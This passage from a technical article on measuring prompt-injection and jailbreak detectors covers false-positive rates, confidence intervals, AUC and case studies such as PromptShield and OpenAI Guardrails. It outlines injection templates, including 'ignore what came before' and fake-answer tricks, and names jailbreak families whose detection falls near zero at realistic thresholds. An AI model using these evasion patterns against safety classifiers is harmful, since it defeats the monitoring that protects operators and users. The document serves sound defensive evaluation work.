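where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a chosen risk, say 5%. The table shows how many benign items may then score above the threshold when the limit is 0.1%.

| Held-out benign items | Allowed above the threshold by the obvious method | Allowed with 95% confidence |
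|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 |

With fewer than 2,995 benign items, even setting the threshold at the highest benign score is not enough to be confident that the false-positive rate is under 0.1%. Leaving a safety margin also means missing more attacks, because the threshold is stricter. An author with 10,000 benign items has to aim for 0.04% to be confident of staying under 0.1%, while one with 100,000 can aim for 0.083%. Collecting more benign data can therefore raise the detection rate without changing the model.

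The guarantee covers only new items that resemble the held-out ones, and thresholds often fail on other kinds of traffic. It also requires authors to set the threshold on data separate from the test data. Arp and colleagues list calibrating a threshold on the test set as a common pitfall. Doing so inflates results, and an operator may be unable to reach the same operating point on real traffic. Unlike most of the pitfalls they describe, this one is easy to fix by using a separate validation set.

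A threshold is also specific to one trained model. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold that maximised F1 on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance hardly changed because F1 was nearly flat across much of that range. But an operator who retrained the model and kept the old threshold could get a very different FPR.

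A paper might report its result like this, with invented numbers: "We used 10,000 benign items to set the threshold for an FPR of at most 0.1%. On separate test data, the classifier flagged 7 of 10,000 benign items (0.07%, 95% interval 0.03% to 0.14%) and 620 of 1,000 attacks (62%, 95% interval 59% to 65%)." The paper should report both the target FPR and the measured FPR because they will nearly always differ.

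### How many benign items a claim needs

If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n benign items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the FPR when a test finds no false positives. Showing that the FPR is below 1% therefore takes about 300 benign items with no false positives, while 0.1% takes about 3,000 and 0.01% about 30,000.

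These minimums assume no errors. Showing an FPR below 0.1% takes about 4,700 items with one error and about 10,500 with five. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% has less than a one in four chance of getting through 3,000 items without an error. Testing it on close to 20,000 benign items would give a four in five chance of showing that its FPR is below 0.1%.

The next table gives the 95% interval when the measured FPR is 0.1%.

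| Benign items flagged | 95% interval for the true FPR |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 of 5,000 | 0.03% to 0.23% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100 of 100,000 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

On the example service, 5 errors in 5,000 would be compatible with between about 300 and 2,300 false alarms a day, and an operator would plan very differently for 300 than for 2,300.

Detection rates need intervals too. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for agents that browse the web, includes a set of only 84 malicious comments. For a detection rate of 61% on that set, it reports an interval of 50% to 71%.

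All these intervals assume independent items, but test sets often violate that assumption. Shire and Kim built one of their sets by rewriting each of 666 prompts in three ways. The resulting 1,998 items carry less information than 1,998 unrelated prompts would, because a detector that wrongly flags one version will often flag the others. A standard remedy is to compute the interval with a bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on many random resamples of the test set, drawing whole groups of related items instead of single items.

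Wrong labels are also a problem at low false-positive rates. Shire and Kim had two people check 200 supposedly benign prompts, and they disagreed about whether one was benign, a disagreement rate of 0.5% (interval 0.1% to 2.8%). If 0.5% of a benign test set were really attacks, a perfect detector would appear to have an FPR of 0.5%, five times a limit of 0.1%. Authors should therefore read every item labeled benign that their detector flags, which is only about ten items at an FPR of 0.1% on 10,000 benign items. Arp and colleagues warn against removing items with uncertain labels from test data, so it is safest to report the error count before and after any corrections.

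### PromptShield as a worked case

*PromptShield* is one of the few papers on injection detection to focus on the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. It shows how much this metric reveals, but also how easily a paper can report it at false-positive rates too low for the data to support. Jacob and colleagues built their benchmark from public datasets. The benign items are chat messages and structured requests from applications, which combine an instruction with text or code to work on. The injections appear only in application requests.

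Most of the injections follow one of four templates. The simplest adds the attacker's instruction at the end of the text. Another tells the model to ignore what came before, then gives the instruction. A third supplies a fake answer to the original task so that the model moves on to the attacker's task, and the last combines these techniques. The benchmark also includes injections from a public hacking competition and an earlier research framework.

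Jacob and colleagues trained their main detector, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 items, about half of them attacks. They also trained a version based on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. They tested both, along with five existing detectors, on about 24,000 items. The training and test sets come largely from different datasets and use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction, so a detector can't succeed by memorising the wording.

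| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.5% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 3.4% | no threshold | no threshold |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | no threshold |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
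| PromptShield (DeBERTa) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | no threshold |
| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but at 1% FPR it catches only 12.8% of injections, while InjecGuard catches 20.4%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-positive rates, but in their results PromptGuard catches more injections than InjecGuard at 0.1% FPR and fewer at 0.05%.

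The main PromptShield detector has a nearly perfect AUC of 0.998, but the AUC doesn't show how many attacks the detector misses when false alarms must be rare. It catches 94.8% of injections at 1% FPR but only 65.3% at 0.1%. If it performed the same way on the example service, the operator could catch about 95 attacks a day with 10,000 false alarms, or about 65 attacks a day with 1,000.

The rightmost column, at an FPR of 0.05%, depends on very few false positives. Jacob and colleagues don't state how many of the 24,000 test items were benign, but an FPR of 0.05% would mean 12 errors if all of them were and 6 if half were. Six errors in 12,000 gives an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.11%, so the true FPR could easily be 0.1%. The results show signs of this noise. At 0.05%, a version of the detector trained on 5,000 items caught 50.7% of injections and the version trained on 20,000 caught 47.5%,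 although the larger training set did better in every other column. Jacob and colleagues also found that their results varied most at very low false-positive rates, depending on which training items they had set aside for validation.

They also chose each detector's threshold on the test data, by searching its ROC curve for a threshold whose FPR was within 25% of the target. They admit that they should have used the validation set and recommend that future work do so. Since they treated every detector the same way, the large gaps between detectors would probably remain if the thresholds came from validation data. But the table can't show that an operator who fixed the threshold in advance would have got an FPR of 0.1%, because they chose the thresholds to give roughly that rate on the test data.

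The validation set was too small to set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR. It held about 1,000 items drawn at random from a balanced training set, so only about 500 were benign, and a single false positive among 500 is an FPR of 0.2%. To report results at 0.1%, a paper has to set aside thousands of benign items from the start for choosing the threshold.

Meta's own figure for PromptGuard at 1% FPR (71%) may also not be directly comparable with the 12.8% in the table. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the Meta paper that introduced PromptGuard, the benign items in Meta's test were similar to the attack items but with the injection removed. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on those items may give a quite different FPR on a mixture of chat and application requests.

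The two teams may have used different outputs. PromptGuard gives separate scores for "injection" and "jailbreak". Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak score, because the injection score flagged harmless inputs such as "hello!" and PromptGuard's developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to their definition of an injection. So the drop from 71% to 13% is good evidence that a detection rate measured on one test set doesn't hold on another, but weaker evidence that Meta's test was too easy. Meta advised developers to fine-tune PromptGuard on their own application's data before using it.

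### When no threshold gives the wanted rate

"No threshold" in the table means that the detector could reach the target FPR only at a threshold of 1.0, where it flags nothing. Jacob and colleagues record the detection rate in these cases as 0%. The usual cause is tied scores. If many benign items share the highest score, the operator has to flag all of them or none.

Suppose 8 of 10,000 benign items and 300 of 1,000 attacks all get the maximum score of 1. Flagging them gives a detection rate of 30% at an FPR of 0.08%, and any stricter threshold flags nothing. Some software draws a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve and would report a detection rate of about 19% at an FPR of 0.05%. An operator could achieve that only by flagging a random subset of the tied items.

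Many ties come from rounding. Classifiers tend to give extreme scores. On a set of benign prompts about security topics, one of Shire and Kim's detectors scored 63% of items at 0.1 or below and 32% at 0.9 or above. Most classifiers convert a raw score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1, and very high raw scores become probabilities so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1, so it can't represent the threshold of 0.99988 that PromptGuard needed for an FPR of 1%. Authors can often recover a usable threshold by saving the raw scores at higher precision.

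If a tool returns only a verdict, an author can report only its single operating point, with intervals. Shire and Kim ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 for verdicts only and left them out of their AUC comparison. If the tool is a language model whose internals are accessible, the probability it assigns to each possible answer can serve as a score. PromptShield's main detector is a language model trained to answer 1 or 0, and Jacob and colleagues drew its ROC curve from its output scores.

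### More recent results

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested a wide range of detectors at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They trained their own models on 694 prompts, then tested them on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three sets from new sources. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and for a simple baseline that weighs the words in a prompt. The number after each ± is the standard deviation over three random splits of the training data.

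| Test set | Benign items | Errors allowed at 1% FPR | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Word baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 40 | 0 | 55% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 | 28% ± 23 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | 3 | 44% ± 4 | 34% ± 0.4 | 11% ± 4 |
| Injections and benign prompts with suspicious wording | 339 | 3 | 11% ± 11 | 35% ± 19 | 23% ± 9 |
| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 | 19 | 10% ± 2 | 10% ± 5 | 4% ± 1 |

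Every detector in the study caught fewer than half of the attacks at 1% FPR on every set from new sources. PromptShield's 94.8% is far higher, but its detector was a much larger model trained on almost thirty times as much data, so the two results don't conflict.

The choice of metric again changed which detector looked best. On the benign prompts with suspicious wording, the word baseline had the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign items), at 0.81 against DeBERTa's 0.73. But at 1% FPR, DeBERTa detected more attacks than the baseline, 35% against 23%. That reversal could be chance, because the standard deviation over three runs was 19 points and the 1% limit allowed only three benign errors.

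The set with 40 benign items can't support a claim about a 1% FPR, since 1% of 40 is only 0.4 items. Even zero false positives on 40 items would show only that the FPR is below about 7%. Akinrele and Gowda fixed their F1 thresholds in advance on validation data, as they should, but read the detection rates at low FPR off the test set's ROC curve. Their validation sets had 41 benign items each, too few to set a threshold for a 1% FPR.

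They also ran LLM Guard, a security toolkit that uses the ProtectAI v2 classifier. At 1% FPR, it had the highest detection rate of the detectors compared on the standard benchmark, but it caught none of the injections in the set with suspiciously worded benign text.

### Is one point on the curve enough?

Critics can fairly call any single FPR arbitrary. Detectors' ROC curves can cross, so an author can pick the FPR that favours their own method. Jacob and colleagues trained detectors on three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model. At 1% FPR, the middle-sized detector caught 70.7% of injections and the largest caught 55.6%, but at 0.1% FPR, the middle-sized detector caught 34.7% and the largest caught 40.6%. Either detector could look better in a paper that reported only one of these rates.

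A false-positive rate is not arbitrary if it is based on an operator's budget. A researcher with no particular operator in mind can report the detection rate at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and, if there is enough benign data, 0.01%, along with the full ROC curve. Choosing these rates before seeing the results keeps the researcher from picking one that makes the classifier look good.

Critics are also right that a single point is noisy, as the last column of the PromptShield table shows. Some researchers therefore average over a range of FPRs. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, reports the partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve, and argues that it is more stable than a single point. This may well help when comparing methods, but it doesn't tell an operator how many attacks the classifier will catch at the threshold in use. The upper end of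 the range is as arbitrary as a single point, and nine tenths of a range from 0 to 1% lies above 0.1%. Averaging also adds no benign data, so the same few high-scoring benign items still determine the left end of the curve. The better fix is to collect more benign items, which are usually much easier to get than realistic attacks.

Papers that report detection rates at different FPRs are hard to compare, but it is sometimes possible. Lowering a detector's threshold can only add flags, so its detection rate never falls as the FPR rises. If one detector catches 60% of attacks at 0.1% FPR, it catches at least 60% at 1% FPR on the same data. A second detector that catches 55% of those attacks at 1% FPR is therefore worse at that FPR, but one that catches 70% could be better or worse.

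Agreeing on a standard FPR would not make results from different test sets comparable. ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.705 on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark and 0.974 on Shire and Kim's. The detection rate at a low FPR is likely to vary at least as much, because its threshold depends only on the extreme end of the benign scores. Publishing the score and label of every test item would help later comparisons most, since anyone could then calculate the detection rate at whatever FPR they need and count the errors used to calculate it.

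## What AUC and effect sizes show and what they hide

Many papers report AUC, either alongside or instead of the detection rate at a low false-positive rate. There are good reasons to report AUC, but few of them matter to an operator who has to choose a threshold.

### The case for AUC

AUC needs no threshold, so a researcher doesn't have to guess how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. It also stays the same when the share of attacks in the test set changes, unlike precision or F1.

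AUC is also steadier than the detection rate at a low FPR when data is scarce. With 100 attacks and 100 benign items, AUC uses every item's score, in 10,000 attack-benign pairs. A measured AUC of 0.92 would have a 95% interval of about 0.88 to 0.96. The detection rate at a 1% FPR on the same data depends heavily on the two highest benign scores. If the true rate were 37%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 65%.

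*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting any one mistake, defined as a benign item ranked immediately above an attack, raises AUC by the same amount. The paper recommends AUC for comparing methods with no particular deployment in mind, because someone making that comparison has no reason to care more about one mistake than another.

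### Where the area lies

Operators have reason to care more about some mistakes than others. False-positive rates (FPRs) above 1% make up 99% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, and on the example service they would mean more than 10,000 false alarms a day. An improvement at a 40% FPR raises AUC as much as an equally large improvement at 0.1%, although no operator would run a classifier that flags 40% of innocent requests.

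A classifier that caught nothing at FPRs up to 1% and everything above that would have an AUC of 0.99. If no scores are tied, the lowest detection rate at a false-positive rate α that is compatible with a given AUC is

1 − (1 − AUC) / α

or zero if this is negative. An AUC of 0.998 therefore guarantees at least 80% detection at 1% FPR, but guarantees nothing at 0.1%. To guarantee 90% detection at 0.1% FPR, the AUC would have to be 0.9999.

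A mediocre AUC can also hide a useful classifier. Suppose a detector perfectly recognises one kind of attack, which makes up half of all attacks, and guesses at random on the rest. Its AUC is only 0.75, but on the example service it could catch 50 attacks a day with no false alarms.

### From effect size to detection rate

The effect size d is the difference between the mean scores of attacks and benign items, measured in standard deviations. When the two groups have different spreads, researchers usually divide the difference by a pooled standard deviation, which for groups of equal size is the square root of the average of the two variances.

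If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, d determines the AUC and the detection rate at every threshold. Shift and rescale the scores so that benign items have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks then have mean d and standard deviation 1. Pick one attack and one benign item at random. The difference between their scores follows a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation √2, and AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

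AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the detection rate, let z be the threshold that a share α of benign items exceeds. It is 2.33 for an FPR of 1%, 3.09 for 0.1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. The share of attacks above z is

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

| d | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 0.1% FPR | Detection at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
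| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Raising d from 2 to 3 adds only 0.06 to the AUC but more than triples detection at 0.1% FPR. Catching 90% of attacks at that rate takes a d of about 4.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.999. A classifier with a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, would catch about 1% of attacks at 0.1% FPR.

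Real scores rarely follow two neat bell curves, and an author can check how far off the assumption is. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, a study of how LLMs express confidence, use the relation in reverse, estimating d from a pair of measured rates:

d = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)

Under the equal-spread assumption, every operating point should give the same effect size, d. For the main PromptShield detector, d is 3.95 at 1% FPR, 3.74 at 0.5%, 3.48 at 0.1% and 3.23 at 0.05%. The AUC of 0.998 implies a d of 4.07, which would predict 84% detection at 0.1% FPR, but Jacob and colleagues measured 65.3%.

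### Why a tiny p-value is weaker evidence still

Some papers report only that attacks score significantly higher than benign items, with a very small p-value. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference in means at least this large if the two groups had the same mean. With n items in each group, the test statistic is d × √(n/2), so even a tiny gap becomes highly significant with enough test items.

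A classifier with a d of 0.2, tested on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign items, would have a p-value of about 0.000008. Its AUC would be only 0.56, and at 0.1% FPR it would catch 0.2% of attacks, compared with 0.1% for flagging at random. Testing it on 10,000 of each would lower the p-value to below 10⁻⁴⁰ without making the classifier any better. A much better classifier, with a d of 3, would have a p-value of about 0.0015 if tested on only five attacks and five benign items.

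### Equal AUC, unequal use

Two classifiers can have the same AUC and the same d and still differ enormously at the threshold an operator needs. Keep the benign scores at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but let the attack scores have mean μ and standard deviation s. The formulas become

AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)) and detection rate = Φ((μ − z) / s)

Each of the three classifiers below has an AUC of 0.921 and, using the pooled standard deviation, a d of 2.

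| Attack spread (s) | Gap between means (μ) | Detection at 0.1% FPR | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 10% FPR | Detection at 30% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 51% | 66% | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% | 37% | 76% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.1% | 7% | 73% | 98% |

With about 1,000 false alarms a day on the example service, the first classifier would catch 51 attacks a day and the third would catch one every eight days. The third has the same AUC because it does better at high FPRs, where it catches nearly every attack.

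At a strict threshold, a classifier catches only the attacks with the highest scores. If attack scores are widely spread, many attacks score far above any benign item, even though others score low. If the spread is narrow, every attack scores moderately high, but a few benign items score higher than almost all of them.

The narrow case is plausible. Bell curves with a gap of 3.25 and an attack spread of 0.57 reproduce the main PromptShield detector's AUC and come within about four percentage points of each of its four measured detection rates. They fit much better than curves with equal spreads, though this doesn't prove that the detector's scores have that shape.

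For the same reason, a classifier with a higher AUC can catch fewer attacks at a low false positive rate (FPR). PromptGuard beat InjecGuard on AUC but caught fewer injections at 1% FPR. A high AUC over all attacks can also hide near-zero detection of one attack family.

### OpenAI's Guardrails results

OpenAI publishes both AUC and recall at 1% FPR for Guardrails, a toolkit of checks that developers can add to their applications. Its injection check asks an LLM whether an agent's tool call, or the data a tool returns, fits what the user asked for. The LLM gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the confidence threshold.

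In November 2025, OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gave results for six models on 500 attacks and 500 benign items, all synthetic. The later version covers four of those models on a new test set of 1,486 attacks and 97 benign items. Most of the new set comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether injections can hijack an agent doing office, travel and banking tasks.

| Model | AUC, first set | Recall at 1% FPR, first set | AUC, second set | Recall at 1% FPR, second set |
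|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99.8% | 0.993 | 58.5% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 99.8% | 0.954 | 0% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.9987 | 99.6% | not listed | not listed |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 99.8% | 0.979 | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 98.6% | 0.987 | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 0% | not listed | not listed |

On the first set, gpt-4.1-nano has an AUC that would look good in many papers. If its scores for attacks and benign items followed bell curves of equal spread, that AUC would imply 46% recall at 1% FPR. Its actual recall there is zero. That figure makes the model look worse than it is, because OpenAI also reports 98.2% precision at 80% recall, which implies an FPR of about 1.5% on a balanced set. So gpt-4.1-nano catches at least 80% of attacks when it may flag seven or eight of the 500 benign items, but none when it may flag only five.

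OpenAI doesn't give an explanation, but the most likely one is that several benign items tie with most of the attacks at the top confidence value. Research on other tasks has found that LLMs use few distinct confidence values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine LLMs on yes-or-no questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the models' stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 distinct thresholds, even where it ranked items well.

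The confidence values also cluster near the top of the scale, where the threshold must be set to get a low FPR. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 in 68% of cases. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of items.

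Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because tied scores stay tied. Sun and colleagues found that token probabilities, where a provider exposes them, give finer scores at little cost. Asking ten sub-questions and combining the answers gave up to 282 distinct score levels, but sometimes made the ranking worse. When this combined score replaced stated confidence for GPT-4.1-mini on one set of yes-or-no questions, the number of levels rose from 6 to 184, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.976 to 0.772.

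The zeros on the second set have a simpler cause. One false alarm among 97 benign items is an FPR of 1.03%, so recall at 1% FPR is the share of attacks that score above every benign item. If a single benign item has the top score, recall is zero. Even zero false alarms on this set would show only that a detector's FPR is below about 3%.

The second set's precision figures look much better than its recall at 1% FPR because the set has about 15 attacks for every benign item. At 95% recall, the default model's precision is 99.86%, which means about two false alarms among the 97 benign items, or an FPR of roughly 2%. On the example service, the same recall and FPR would give a precision of about 0.5%.

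OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports a similar pattern on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, has an AUC of 0.928 but zero recall at 1% FPR, while gpt-4.1 has an AUC of 0.999 and 100% recall. The zero isn't due to a small sample, since a 1% limit on about 2,000 benign conversations allows 20 false alarms. The default model's precision at 90% recall implies an FPR of about 3%. At 95% recall its precision is 50%, the same as if it flagged every conversation. OpenAI warns that smaller models give noisier confidence estimates. It also advises developers to raise the threshold if they see too many false positives, but on this benchmark, raising it enough to get the default model below 1% FPR would have left it catching essentially no attacks.

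In one toxicity detection example, recall at a low FPR is poor but not zero. OpenAI's *NSFW Text Detection* tests four models on 500 social media posts that are unsuitable for work and 500 that are suitable. Their AUCs run from 0.952 to 0.963, but their recall at 1% FPR is only 3% to 10%. The best of them, gpt-5-mini, catches 95% of the unsuitable posts at an FPR of about 9%, but 10% at an FPR of 1%. A 1% FPR allows five false positives here, so six unsuitable posts mislabelled as suitable and ranked near the top would be enough to produce this drop.

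### Partial AUC

Partial AUC still summarizes the ROC curve in one number, but it covers only the FPRs at which an operator might run the classifier. For FPRs from 0 to 1%, its maximum is 0.01. Dividing it by 0.01 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is easier to interpret.

For the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.921, that average is 60%, 26% and 3%, from the widest attack spread to the narrowest. Partial AUC therefore differs between classifiers that have the same full AUC and d. But it is still an average, so it can be much higher than the detection rate at a particular FPR. The third classifier's 3% is about twenty times its detection rate at 0.1% FPR.

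Authors should say how they scaled partial AUC. The popular Python library scikit-learn rescales it so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. On that scale, the second classifier's 26% becomes 0.63, which a reader could mistake for an ordinary AUC.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

McDermott and colleagues reject the common advice to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUC whenever one class is rare. They used software to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area is better when one class is rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

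In their own analysis, they first write both areas as averages over the attacks, using each attack's score as a threshold and computing the FPR there. AUC is 1 minus the average of these FPRs. The precision-recall area is 1 minus a weighted average, in which each FPR is multiplied by the share of benign items and divided by the share of all items flagged at that threshold. Because few items are flagged at high thresholds, false positives there count more.

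The ten-item example from the start shows the difference. It has three mistakes, as McDermott and colleagues define them, and the table shows the effect of correcting one of them by swapping its two scores. The precision-recall area here is the average of the precision at each attack's score.

| Pair corrected | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.808 |
| Benign 0.84, attack 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.858 |
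| Benign 0.62, attack 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.835 |
| Benign 0.41, attack 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.826 |

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which mistakes do more harm, not on how rare the positive class is. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse than misses. When misses are much worse, as in cancer screening, they recommend AUC because the threshold will then be low.

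The rarity of attacks still matters for a safety classifier because it affects where the threshold should be. Suppose that a missed attack on the example service is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. Benign exchanges outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so flagging every benign exchange would be about ten times as bad as missing every attack. The operator would therefore need a fairly strict threshold, even though each miss is much worse than a false flag. For most safety classifiers, then, the precision-recall area emphasizes roughly the right thresholds, but papers should state this reason for using it.

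Precision-recall area has a further drawback when attacks are more common in some groups than in others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose whichever small change to the scores most improved the overall metric. Choosing by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking within both groups. A developer who tunes a safety classifier by precision-recall area could therefore neglect a language or topic in which attacks are rare.

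A high precision-recall area doesn't guarantee detection at a low FPR either. Akinrele and Gowda built a hybrid detector that switches between models depending on how confident the first one is. On held-out prompts from its training sources, it had a precision-recall area of 0.95 but caught no attacks at 1% FPR. Attacks made up 73% of that test set, so random scores would have had an area of about 0.73. The set had only 40 benign prompts, but the hybrid also caught no attacks at 1% FPR on the standard injection benchmark, which has 1,993. Its precision-recall area there was 0.71.

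On the benign prompts with suspicious wording, the word baseline beat DeBERTa on macro-F1, AUC (0.92 against 0.88) and precision-recall area (0.91 against 0.86), but not at 1% FPR. The leads in AUC and precision-recall area are also small compared with the variation between training runs.

### When to report AUC or d

AUC is a good main result for a paper that compares methods and makes no claim about deployment. For example, a researcher might want to know which layer of a model carries the most information about jailbreaks, or whether a new training method improves the ranking of attacks at all. AUC is also the better choice when there are too few benign items to measure a low FPR. With 100 benign items, a researcher can report AUC with a confidence interval and say that the data can't support a result at 0.1% FPR.

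The effect size is useful for measuring how strongly an internal signal separates attacks from benign text, and for planning. For example, if a team's probe has a d of 2 and its scores are close to bell-shaped, the first table shows that the team would need to roughly double d to catch most attacks at 0.1% FPR. A paper that reports d should also plot the two score distributions and give the mean and standard deviation of each, so that readers can use the formula for unequal spreads. It should label any detection rate calculated from these statistics as an extrapolation if the FPR is too low for the test set to measure.

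## How to measure false positives on the traffic the classifier will see

A threshold that flags 1% of one collection of benign prompts may flag 5% or 20% of another. An operator needs to know the realized FPR, which is the false positive rate on new traffic once the threshold is fixed.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A team at the University at Albany measured the gap for jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. The team tested five detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four detectors use the model's internal computation, and the fifth uses only the text.

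- MTK keeps a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it checks which reference prompts lie nearest to the new one. It flags a prompt whose pattern across layers is unusual for benign text.
- GradSafe looks at the adjustments that training on a prompt would make to the model, and compares them with those for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
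- The linear probe learns from MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.
- Windowed perplexity measures how improbable each stretch of text is, which exposes gibberish.

The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a set of instructions that employees of the software company Databricks wrote to train a model. It then ran the detectors on 500 benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table shows the realized FPRs.

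| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On Llama-2, MTK flagged close to 5% of held-out Dolly prompts and, at the same threshold, caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families. Resetting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts gave a realized FPR of 5.4% and lowered average detection to 57.0%, a drop that a paper testing only on Dolly would have missed.

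Chance explains little of the gap. The team calculated that, even with a sample of only 200 prompts, chance alone would rarely push the realized rate above about 9%, and most of the results are higher than that. When the team set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR stayed below the rate that the Dolly threshold gave. Obvious jailbreaks among the users' prompts don't explain the gap either. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the Dolly thresholds gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, and removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers barely changed that.

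Part of the explanation is that MTK's reference bank, which is also the probe's training data, contains 300 Dolly prompts. The team kept those exact prompts out of its tests, but other Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, which lowers the threshold. This can't be the full explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. Presumably real users also write differently from the Databricks employees who wrote Dolly.

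Thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. A researcher without access to production traffic can therefore set the threshold on one collection of real users' prompts and report the FPR on another.

A classifier can also refuse less traffic in deployment than planned. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Users benefit from fewer false refusals, but the classifier misses attacks that it could have caught at the false positive rate the operator was willing to accept.

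### Attack families that slip under the new threshold

Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts fixed the false positives but exposed large gaps in detection. The table gives some of MTK's results after the reset, with the lowest detection rates first. SAA adds a string of characters chosen by an automated search, AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates, and DrAttack splits a request into parts.

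| Model | Attack family | AUC | Detection rate | Realized FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama-2 | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3 | AutoDAN | 0.984 | 95.6% | 3.2% |

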